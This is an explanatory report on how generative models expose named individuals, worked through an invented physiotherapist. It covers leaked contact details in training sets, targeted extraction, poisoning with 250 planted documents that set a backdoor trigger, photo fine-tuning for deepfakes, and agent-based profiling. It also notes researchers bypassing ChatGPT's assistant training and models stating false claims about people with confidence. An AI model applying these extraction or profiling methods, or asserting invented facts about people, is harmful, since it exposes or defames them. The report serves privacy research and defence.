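# Personal training data and attacks on named individuals with generative models

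## Three ways a generative model can be turned on one person

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or sound after training on a very large collection of examples. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, which generate text. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn a written description into a picture. Developers take most of their training material from the public web, much of which is about particular people, including what they do for a living, who sued them and what their children look like.

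A generative model can recite someone's details to a stranger. This was privacy researchers' first worry, and it does happen. An attacker can also plant text on the web so that a later model trains on it, or give a finished model the person's photographs or online traces directly. These attacks have different requirements, and a protection against one may not stop another.

### How the models learn

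A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 6.9 if that probability was one in a thousand and about 0.7 if it was one in two. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time. The weights are the numbers that turn the model's input into its output, and they hold everything it has learned. Pythia-6.9b, a research model, has 6.9 billion of them.

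Pretraining repeats this procedure over billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't distinguish grammar from personal details, so the model is trained to predict a phone number in the same way as any other text. But the model has far too few weights to store everything. Pythia's developers, for example, trained it on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens, or dozens for every weight. Most pages have only a slight effect on the weights. The model stores a few strings so exactly that it can reproduce them, which researchers call memorization. In a looser kind of storage, called association, the model links a name to a fact and can produce the fact without the original wording.

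Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of data. According to NIST (2025), the American standards agency, developers usually make an assistant by pretraining a model on raw internet text, fine-tuning it on a much smaller number of high-quality example answers, and then training it further with rewards for the answers people prefer.

People outside companies also fine-tune models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, which people can use only through a website or interface the developer controls, from open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify without the developer's oversight.

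Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the model estimate the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise actually added. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a caption, until a picture appears. A person's name in a caption works like any other word, so if the training data includes many photographs captioned with someone's name, that name steers the noise removal towards their face.

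### How a phone number gets into a training set

Developers usually start building a text training set from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and publishes the archives. They extract the plain text and discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt such a pipeline in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using the tools behind Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Its filters remove poor text, so a well-written page containing someone's mobile number can pass through them.

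Some developers try to remove contact details, usually by searching for strings of the right shape, but this is difficult to do accurately. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab ran improved detectors over the Pile and found 1.28 million apparent North American phone numbers. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000 were real (much of the rest was part numbers and the like). For email addresses, they estimated 12.6 million. The Pile also has a large legal portion, mostly American court opinions, which routinely name the people involved and recount what happened to them. Names and contact details often appear together. For *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), researchers searched mC4, a multilingual web corpus, and collected pages on which exactly one name appeared with an email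 address and a phone number.

Image collections reveal even more. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned pictures gathered from Common Crawl. It found credit cards, passports, driving licences and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. It estimates that the whole set holds at least 136,000 résumés of people who can also be found online. CommonPool's face-blurring step misses at least 100 million pictures of faces, according to the same audit.

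Taking down the original often doesn't help. Hong and colleagues traced an image of a document with a social security number to an account in its apparent owner's name, but they also found the image on an unrelated hosting site, so deleting the post would have left that copy online.

Family photographs enter training data the same way. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned pictures whose subsets were used to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. It found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some from personal blogs and some with the child's name in the caption or web address. Many did not seem to be findable through an ordinary search. LAION, the German nonprofit that runs the dataset, promised to remove the photographs, and Human Rights Watch later reported that it had removed some. LAION also argued that children and their guardians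 were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet. Removing a link from the dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on the picture.

For most commercial models, people cannot find out whether a given model trained on a page about them. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes the published summaries as very difficult to find, and a summary of sources would not list the people who appear in them.

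### Four terms from data-protection law

The main European law here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and calls that person the data subject. Information can qualify without a name, such as a phone number that somebody can trace to its owner or a recognisable photograph. Information that is already public also counts, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

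A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that scrapes the web to train a model is a controller for that scraping and training, as is a club that puts its members' numbers in a newsletter for that use of the numbers. A supervisory authority is the independent public body that each member state sets up to enforce the regulation and receive complaints from data subjects.

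In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if somebody could use it to identify a person. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. Whether a model's weights count as personal data is a separate dispute.

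### A physiotherapist and a politician

Mira Tolvane, an invented example, is a physiotherapist in an EU country. She has no Wikipedia page, but her mobile number appears in a club newsletter that three websites have copied, and 20 photographs of her are public. Most working adults probably have about as much personal information in public.

A famous politician appears in far more training data than Mira does. In Hong and colleagues' sample of CommonPool, Donald Trump's name came up more than twice as often as any other celebrity's. Language models likewise train on a politician's biography in thousands of different wordings, so they form strong associations with the name. For Mira, the training data contains only one text, repeated three times. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct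 anything unique about one of them.

So obscurity gives Mira some protection, but she also has more to lose from a leak. Most of what a model can recite about the politician is already in the newspapers, and a press office and many journalists will respond to a false story about the politician. Mira has only one mobile number and nobody to issue a correction. How much obscurity protects her depends on which attack she faces.

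### Drawing out what the model learned

In an extraction attack, someone queries a model to recover its training data. The attacker needs only what NIST calls query access, which means sending text and reading the replies as any customer can. The attack can work against a particular person only if their data was used in pretraining or later fine-tuning.

How much the attacker has to know depends on the aim. An untargeted attack, in which anyone's data will do, requires almost no knowledge. In experiments for *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 prompts that named nobody, and the replies contained, on average, 374 different email addresses from its training data. The researchers had to check each address against that data because models also make up realistic-looking addresses.

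A targeted attack is aimed at one person. The attacker needs at least a name, and more context helps. When Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9b the text that came just before each of 483 real contact details in the Pile, the model completed 13.6% of them exactly. That is a lot of leakage for a model's developer to answer for, but it is a weaker threat to Mira than it looks, since an attacker who can type out the newsletter up to her number presumably has the newsletter. The attacker who matters for her has only her name, or arrives after all three sites have gone offline.

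### Planting data for the model to learn

Poisoning means adding data to a training set to change what the model later does. The attacker does not touch the model and needs only a way to get text onto pages that developers will scrape, plus some idea of what to plant. Mira need not have been in the training data beforehand, because the attacker can put her there, for instance next to a false accusation. In one variant, planted text makes a model more likely to repeat genuine data from elsewhere in its training set, which works against Mira only if her newsletter is already in that set.

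In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tested, although 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. People had previously assumed that a poisoner must control some fixed share of the training data, which would put large models out of reach. The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model produce gibberish, so the result does not carry over directly to lies about a person. Still, a rare name is like a rare trigger phrase in that the planted text has little other text to compete with, whereas a politician's name already appears in a great deal of text.

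Getting the documents into the training set is the harder part. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the final data. At that rate, 250 documents take about 190,000 attempts. An organised campaign could manage this with automated posting, but a resentful former patient probably could not, and would have to wait for the next model to be trained before seeing any result.

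### Supplying the person's data oneself

The remaining attack, personalization, does not rely on the original training data. The attacker fine-tunes an image model on photographs of one person until it can depict that person in any scene. LoRA, a version that takes less computation, trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker needs the photographs and what NIST calls model control, the ability to change the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has that control.

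Hawkins and colleagues found that as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a good home computer can be enough to make a model variant that depicts a particular person. They counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads between them. In the 2,000 or so that they examined closely, 96% of the subjects were women. Some were celebrities, but others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone could make a variant depicting Mira from her 20 photographs, even if no model had ever been trained on a picture of her.

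Something similar is possible with text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as web search, so it can look a person up instead of relying on its training data. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from little more than a full name and an employer or university, then collects and combines public traces, including details that institutions innocently publish in newsletters. Its profiles were over 90% accurate, and each took under 10 minutes and cost less than $3. The attacker needs only an ordinary service with web access. Removing Mira from the model's weights would not hinder this attack, because the facts come from the live web.

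Mira might ask a developer to remove what its model has learned about her, which engineers call unlearning. She might alter her photographs before posting them so that a model learns her face poorly, or complain to her supervisory authority under the GDPR. Which of these would help her?

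## Telling a memorized fact from an inference or a guess

Suppose a stranger types Mira's name into a chatbot and it correctly calls her a physiotherapist. Mira's options depend on how the model produced that answer. If it stored a line from her club newsletter, a developer has something to remove. If it only guessed a likely job for a woman with that sort of name, removing the newsletter would not change the answer.

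### Where an answer can come from

Verbatim memorization has the strictest definition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces exactly that string when given k tokens that come right before it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers choose k to suit their purpose. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sets it at 32 and requires the next 32 tokens to match exactly.

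The test for association is looser. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) counts a detail as associated with a person if the model produces it in response to a prompt that identifies the person but does not occur in the training data. "Mira Tolvane's phone number is" would be such a prompt. Prompts copied from the training data generally recover more than prompts built around a name.

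When a model infers a fact about someone, it works from clues, not from stored text about that person. A name alone is a clue to someone's sex, native language and citizenship. A person's own writing reveals more. Staufer cites an experiment in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

A correctly completed email address can look memorized when the model inferred it, because many organisations build addresses from first and last names. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* measured how much of each address already appeared in the prompt. When the largest model tested completed an address correctly, the overlap averaged 90%, compared with 50% when it failed. For phone numbers the figures were 85% and 18%, and many of the correct completions were fax numbers or extensions that differed by a digit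 or two from a number in the prompt.

When a model has neither stored text about a person nor a useful clue, any answer it gives is invented. Some occupation will always be the most probable output, even for a person who does not exist. An invented answer is occasionally true by luck.

A single reply rarely shows which of the four produced it, so researchers compare it with replies that cannot come from memory. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show that skipping this comparison can lead to false findings of memorization. They tested an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen string, and treats success as proof of memorization. With this method, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark from the 2026 basketball finals, which took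 place long after the model's training ended.

In a test on Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just predictable text.

Their remedy is a test with controls, which are strings of the same kind, length and format that the model cannot have trained on. A program scores the suspect string and N controls in the same way, then computes

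p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If Mira's number outscored 99 random numbers of the same format, p would be 0.01, meaning that a number the model had never seen would do that well only one time in a hundred. A string that fails the test may still be in the weights, and a different prompt could bring it out.

How much a correct answer proves depends on the kind of fact as much as on the test. If eight digits of Mira's mobile number follow no pattern, a blind guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so a model that gave the correct number in reply to her name alone would almost certainly have memorized it. Correctly naming her job as physiotherapist would prove very little, because an occupation is much easier to guess.

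### What makes a model store a fact

Larger models memorize more of their training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that greedy decoding recovered 0.76% of the tested strings from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, 1.3% from one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. Strings that occurred more often in the training data were also recovered more often. A single greedy answer can understate what someone would get by asking many times, especially for large models and repeated strings.

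Repetition only partly explains memorization. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* separates text that a model recites because it appeared very often in training, text that it reconstructs because the pattern is easy to continue, and text that it recollects although the text is neither frequent nor predictable. Mira's number would belong to the last group. The model may not have trained on all three copies, because developers often remove duplicate pages first, and Staufer notes that this greatly reduces memorization.

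Associations seem to depend on how much differently worded text about a person is on the web. Measuring this requires testing one person and one fact at a time.

### Scoring one fact about one person

Staufer built such a test, called WikiMem. It draws on Wikidata, a public database, and covers 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to blood type. It needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, but not to the training data.

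To test whether a model links Mira to her job, a program first completes the sentence "Mira Tolvane's occupation is physiotherapist" and adds up the training penalties for its tokens. A low total means that the model finds the sentence likely. The program then scores the sentence with "This person's" in place of her name, to see how likely the job is for anybody. It also scores the sentence with scrambled or slightly altered versions of her name, to see how much the sound of the name contributes. The score for a candidate job is

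(penalty after "this person" − penalty after her name) − (penalty after "this person" − average penalty after similar names).

Finally, the program repeats this for 100 wrong answers of the same type, taken from other people's Wikidata entries. The table shows three of them, with numbers made up for illustration. It leaves out the penalty for the name itself, which is the same for every job.

| Candidate job | After "Mira Tolvane" | After "this person" | After similar names | Score |
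|---|---|---|---|---|
| physiotherapist | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| nurse | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| teacher | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| carpenter | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | −0.2 |

If asked for Mira's job, this imaginary model would output "teacher", which has the lowest penalty after her name, but teacher is a likely answer for anyone. Nurse gains 0.9 when her name replaces "this person", but nearly all of that gain disappears once similar names are taken into account, so it came from the sound of the name. Only physiotherapist becomes much more likely for Mira in particular. Its score of 2.5 means it is about 12 times as probable after her name as after a very similar one.

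Oddly, the "this person" penalty has no effect on the formula's result. Staufer gives both brackets equal weight, so this penalty cancels out, leaving the similar-name penalty minus Mira's own (6.5 − 4.0 for physiotherapist).

Wording can change a model's output, so WikiMem repeats the procedure over 11 phrasings of the same fact. If "physiotherapist" came first in three of them, the model would not have learned Mira's job under Staufer's strict count, but it would have under a lenient count, which accepts any one success. For well-known people and Llama 3.1 8B, the strict rate was 38.8%, while the lenient rate was above 80%. An attacker can try as many phrasings as they like, so the lenient count is closer to the risk. Staufer calls both results memorization, though in the terms used here they measure association.

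Staufer ran the test on 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion weights. It covered the occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship of 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. Every model did better on the well-known group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strict rate for the lesser-known group was 22.4%.

Larger models did better only up to a point. Among lesser-known people, the rate rose from 4.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 11.7% for the one with 6.9 billion weights, then fell to 9.5% for the one with 12 billion. But the margin by which the right answer won kept growing, and verbatim memorization was still increasing at 12 billion weights. Mistral Small, a fairly large model, had no strict association for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. When Staufer questioned a chat version about a few of them, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, it gave only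 generalities, possibly because its developer had filtered the training data.

Mira would probably score lower than any of these averages, because even Staufer's lesser-known subjects have entries in Wikidata and she does not. The test also works less well on facts that people phrase differently from Wikidata, and it used only English.

### Asking GPT-4o about ordinary people

Most commercial chatbots don't let outsiders score a sentence of their choosing. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method for these chatbots in a browser tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe). The tool sends a sentence that ends in a fragment, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Po", and tells the model to return the corrected last word. It tries the first two characters of the true answer and 20 random pairs, in up to five phrasings. If a model returns "Hogwarts"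 even when the fragment is "Po", it has a strong link between the name and the place. LMP2 ranks the answers, mostly by how often each appears, and computes a confidence value that is high when one answer dominates.

The first check of the tool covered eight models and used 100 famous people and 100 people who do not exist. The invented names combined first names and surnames from different countries, and any for which Google suggested a similar real name were dropped. Confidence was higher for the famous people in most models, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Dates of birth gave the best evidence of stored facts. GPT-4o got 83% of them right for the famous people, and the chance of guessing a full date at random is below one in 35,000.

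Three studies with ordinary people followed, involving 458 EU residents in total. The first, with 155 people, was only a survey. In the other two, 303 people each chose three facts from a list of 50, entered their own details, and judged the answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's top answer was right 45% of the time. For 11 of the 50 facts, it was right for at least 60% of the people who chose that fact.

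Some of the 11 are less impressive than they sound. The model correctly gave the number of people a participant had killed for seven participants out of eight, but in the earlier check the answer to this item was zero about 80% of the time. It got awards received right for two participants out of three. Most of the rest are things that a name suggests or that have only a few possible values. The table compares some of them with facts that a name doesn't help predict.

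| Fact | Top answer correct | Participants who said it was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 0% | 19% |

None of the four people who tested their phone number got it back, either.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply giving the most common answer. If it were, it would do well on brown eyes and badly on blue ones, but accuracy stayed fairly high for the less common values too. They call this check exploratory, because some of the groups contain a single person, and they accept that it cannot exclude clues from names. Blue eyes are more common in Poland than in Portugal, and both countries supplied many of the participants, so a model that guessed eye color from the origin of a name would be right for many blue-eyed people.

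Their other figures mostly support the objection. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% among those who thought it did not. It was similar for rare names (45.6%) and common ones (50.0%), although a rare name ought to help a model that had stored something about its owner. In favour of memorization, answers were right 60.8% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the time for others. But this gap may also reflect guessing, since gender is both online and easy to guess, while height is neither. Occupation is a better test of the two explanations, because most participants said theirs was online, yet GPT-4o got it right for only two people in 30.

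Another weakness is that the tool reveals the first two letters of the true answer, which helps little with a surname but narrows an eye colour to one or two possibilities. In a trial on famous people, the share of facts that LMP2 counted as memorized stayed between 53% and 54% whether the tool sent 50 random fragments or none, so the true fragments alone could produce nearly all the successes. LMP2 also subtracts only the "this person" baseline, whereas WikiMem subtracts the effect of similar names as well. Sex or gender, the best result in LMP2, did poorly in WikiMem.

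GPT-4o can therefore produce correct personal details about ordinary people, but the audit is weak evidence that it had stored anything about them.

### Right guesses and false statements

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, concede that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model memorized a claim, inferred it, or guessed it from base rates. They argue that the harm often comes from attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is accurate.

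Sexual orientation is the clearest case. GPT-4o's answer was right for more than 80% of the participants who tested it, and only 44% of them said the information was online. A stranger learns almost nothing from a guess that someone is heterosexual, but a confident statement that someone is gay can lead to that person losing a job or a family. An employer who reads it cannot tell that the model had only a name to go on. An email address that a model pieces together from a name reaches the right inbox just as a memorized one would. Removing pages about a person from the training data does not stop such guesses, because the model does not draw them from those pages.

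The participants regarded only 4% of the answers as privacy violations, though 72% wanted to be able to have a model's output erased or corrected. They had mostly tested harmless things. Fewer than 3% of those who used the tool chose to test phone numbers or medical conditions, which were among the facts that people in the survey feared most.

A model may make false statements with apparent certainty. In LMP2, confidence means only that a model's answers agree with one another. GPT-4o's average confidence about the net worth of famous people was 0.85 out of 1, but about 1% of its answers were right. When asked for a phone number, several models kept returning "+1", the American dialling code.

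A chatbot may claim that Mira has a criminal conviction even though no newsletter, court record or other training text contains that claim. In that case, she has no source to get taken down, and the developer has no training item to make the model unlearn. She needs the model to stop making the claim or replace it with a true one. People have already filed GDPR complaints over false statements of this kind.

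## Extracting a named person's details from a language model

Mira's mobile number, unlike an invented conviction, appears on web pages, so a model may have stored it and a stranger may be able to extract it.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training text, including personal details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025), the team had GPT-2 produce a large volume of text, then used statistical tests to pick out passages that it had probably trained on. Carlini and colleagues also proposed a way to grade such finds. A string is k-eidetic memorized if a model can reproduce it and at most k training documents contain it. Reciting a phone number from three pages (k = 3) is more serious than reciting a slogan from thousands.

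Huang and colleagues (2022) found that language models leaked memorized details but were poor at linking a detail to its owner, and reached the more reassuring conclusion that any specific person ran little risk. A year later, Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from several models. They also got ChatGPT to recite training text by finding a way around the training that makes it behave as an assistant. But they collected whatever text came out, so their results did not contradict the earlier conclusion about specific people. Much of the later work tests how well that conclusion holds when the attacker has more than a name.

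### A real number and the right number

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) represents personal information as pairs [x, y], where x identifies a person and y is a detail about them. A targeted attack must recover the y that belongs to a particular x. If a model asked for Mira's phone number gives someone else's real number, that helps an untargeted attacker but not a targeted one.

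In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, GPT-J-6B leaked 374 real email addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. These emails are part of the Pile, the model's training data. The prompts were blank email headers, and the replies contained about 4,963 different strings that looked like addresses. The researchers could pick out the real ones only because they had a list of the 86,689 Enron addresses in the training data. With a smaller model and prompts that led up to an address, only 27 of 1,632 strings were on the list. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, which the researchers did not check. An attacker without a list could not have told which strings were real addresses.

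Which details a model reveals depends heavily on repetition. The table pools 315,000 replies from the study's seven open models (70 million to 6 billion weights) to three styles of prompt.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
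| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Mira's number would fall in the second row, or in the first if the developer had removed duplicate pages. Even if the model did produce her number, it might do so without her name. Someone whose number is in an email signature that gets copied into every reply is much more exposed.

The amount a model leaks also depends on its size. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the one with 1.4 billion weights leaked about 40 times as many real addresses as the one with 160 million.

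### What the attacker already has

An attacker who has the exact words that came before a detail is in a strong position. Researchers assume the attacker has those words when they call a string extractable, and Subramani and colleagues assumed it in their test of Pythia-6.9b. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) also tested prompts that don't match the exact words. They took 16,700 English passages from the Pile, each leading up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and gave seven open models the 200 tokens before the detail. Then they repeated the test with translations.

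Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual Chinese model, completed 328 of the 4,695 email addresses from the English text and 210 from a French translation. GPT-J-6B, trained mainly on English, dropped from 726 to 121. Translation reduced phone number completions more sharply, with Qwen's count falling from 285 out of 3,000 to 54. The researchers searched the web for 600 of their translations and found no copies, so the models had probably not trained on the translated text.

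Rewording a passage reduced extraction more than translating it did. When a passage was reworded in English, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many of the email addresses and handles. When it was both reworded and translated, they produced about a tenth as many. So a stranger who wants Mira's number doesn't need to write in her language, but does need to stay close to the newsletter's wording.

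Sometimes an attacker has the whole document except for the detail they want, perhaps because a court published it with the phone numbers blacked out. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it cannot directly use the words after the gap. A diffusion language model, which applies the idea behind image generators to text, can use the words on both sides because it was trained to restore randomly hidden words from the text around them.

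Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two diffusion language models on 10,000 Enron messages and then had them fill in hidden details. LLaDA-8B restored 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, up from 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning, so few of its correct answers were guesses. But Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding words alone. It recovered about 50% when the researchers generated 16 candidates and kept the one that best fitted the words on both sides. Diffusion models add a new way to extract data, but they did not leak more than the ordinary model in this test.

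These rates are high partly because the researchers fine-tuned the models on the data they then tried to extract. A fine-tuning set is small, and the model usually trains on it several times, so each message affects the weights far more than a web page does in pretraining. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Enron emails and gave it the text before each phone number. It completed 44.8% of the numbers that had appeared once in the fine-tuning data and 94.4% of those that had appeared five times.

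But Enron's emails have been public for years, so a model may have learned some of them in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Furukawa and Oprea assigned real medical and legal questions from Reddit to fictional users with made-up contact details. They extended each question into a conversation in which the assistant used those details, for instance to edit an email to a doctor, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the conversations. The table gives the share of attempts on the medical data in which the right answer was among the attack's 50 best guesses.

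| Detail | Name only, before fine-tuning | Name only, after | Name and redacted conversation, before | Name and redacted conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The "before" columns show what guessing alone achieves, since the model had not yet trained on any of these people. When the attacker has only a name, guessing accounts for about half of the success on email addresses and most of it on cities. An attacker limited to five guesses would have found 4.6% of the email addresses and 2.5% of the cities. The attack recovered almost no dates of birth, which a name does not help predict. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning added nothing to the top-five success on email addresses for a model with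 3 billion weights, but 13.8 percentage points for one with 14 billion.

This attack would affect Mira's patients if her clinic fine-tuned a chatbot on their messages and then opened it to the public, but it does not affect her newsletter. Clinics can mask personal details before training, but a widely used masking tool that Furukawa and Oprea tested missed nearly half of the locations. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one record, gives a stronger guarantee but somewhat lowers the model's quality.

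Attackers can also do the fine-tuning themselves, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. Furukawa and Oprea describe an earlier attack in which someone with a small set of leaked names and matching details uses such a service to extract other people's details that the model learned in pretraining. An attacker who can plant text in the training data can also make later leaks more likely.

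An attacker who holds the weights can also have a program search for the wording that works best. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, built a small medical chatbot and planted 1,000 invented patients in its training data, each with a name and a disease. A fixed question recovered almost none of the diseases. Optimized wordings recovered 40 to 60 times as many, though still only a few percent. When the planted records varied in phrasing, the best rate was 4.53%, and to reach it the program had to be given the diseases of half the patients and tune its wording on them. A failed question is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a person's details.

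### Asking many times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the right answer has probability p on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model gives Mira's real number with probability 0.001. One try will almost certainly fail, and 100 tries succeed about 10% of the time. For an even chance, the attacker needs

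n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 693 tries,

and for a 95% chance, almost 3,000. For small probabilities, the number of tries needed for an even chance is roughly 0.69/p, so an answer with a probability of one in a million needs about 690,000. A test that records only the model's most probable answer would count Mira's number as safe in all of these cases.

A program can easily ask 693 short questions, but the attacker then has to recognize the right answer. The replies may contain hundreds of different phone numbers, and the real one will probably appear only once, if at all. Choosing the most frequent answer would not help, because a common placeholder such as "+1" would appear far more often. The attacker could call a few numbers to check them, but not hundreds, and could not check a date of birth this way.

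Membership inference tests estimate, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues measured how much these tests help an attacker choose among a model's outputs. They took 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each, and had it write 20 versions of the next 50. The simplest method, taking the version with the highest probability under the model, picked the exact original for 50.8% of passages, and the best of ten more elaborate tests reached only 51.0%. The top guess was wrong about half the time even though the benchmark's makers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

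The tests helped somewhat more in deciding whether to trust a top guess. The best one compares how probable the continuation is with and without the preceding text. When set to accept 5% of wrong guesses, it accepted about 41% of right ones, compared with 37% for plain probability. An attacker could get a list with fairly few wrong guesses, but would lose more than half of the correct answers. These tests also need the model's word probabilities, which a chatbot's ordinary web page does not show.

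### What commercial models have given up

So far, every experimental success rate for pretraining data comes from an open model with at most about 7 billion weights. Researchers prefer such models because, for at least some of them, they can check answers against known training data, which they cannot do for most commercial models. Since leakage rises with model size, results from small models could understate the risk. But companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests about private people, and Nasr and colleagues had to get around that kind of training to extract text from ChatGPT.

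Furukawa and Oprea tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only on data they had supplied through its fine-tuning service. When the attack used only a name, the share of email addresses found among the top 50 guesses rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 13.2% after it. This shows that a company's private fine-tuning data can leak from a commercial model, but it doesn't show what Gemini stored from the web.

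Chen and colleagues tested a situation closer to Mira's. They gave five commercial chatbots, with web search turned off, the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had consented. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 usually answered, making three or four claims per person, none of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the time, and about 7% of the claims it made were correct. All 30 scientists had published research under their own names, so Mira would probably be no worse off.

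Newer models can do better with people who have a larger public presence. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested the reverse task, asking models to name the speaker in an anonymized interview. The 822 speakers were real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, and a language model wrote the interviews from facts on those pages. Without web search, three recent open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) correctly named between 15% and 28% of the speakers. This is good evidence that such models link many people's names to their careers. But recognizing someone from a distinctive career is easier than recalling a phone number, and Mira has no web page about herself.

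### Looking the person up instead

With web search, the five strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's test named 47% to 48% of the speakers. Search also largely solved the problem of telling which names were right. Wen and Li had the models label their confidence in each name, and for six set-ups with search, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names were correct. Without search, Kimi K3's high-confidence names were still nearly always right, but it gave far fewer of them.

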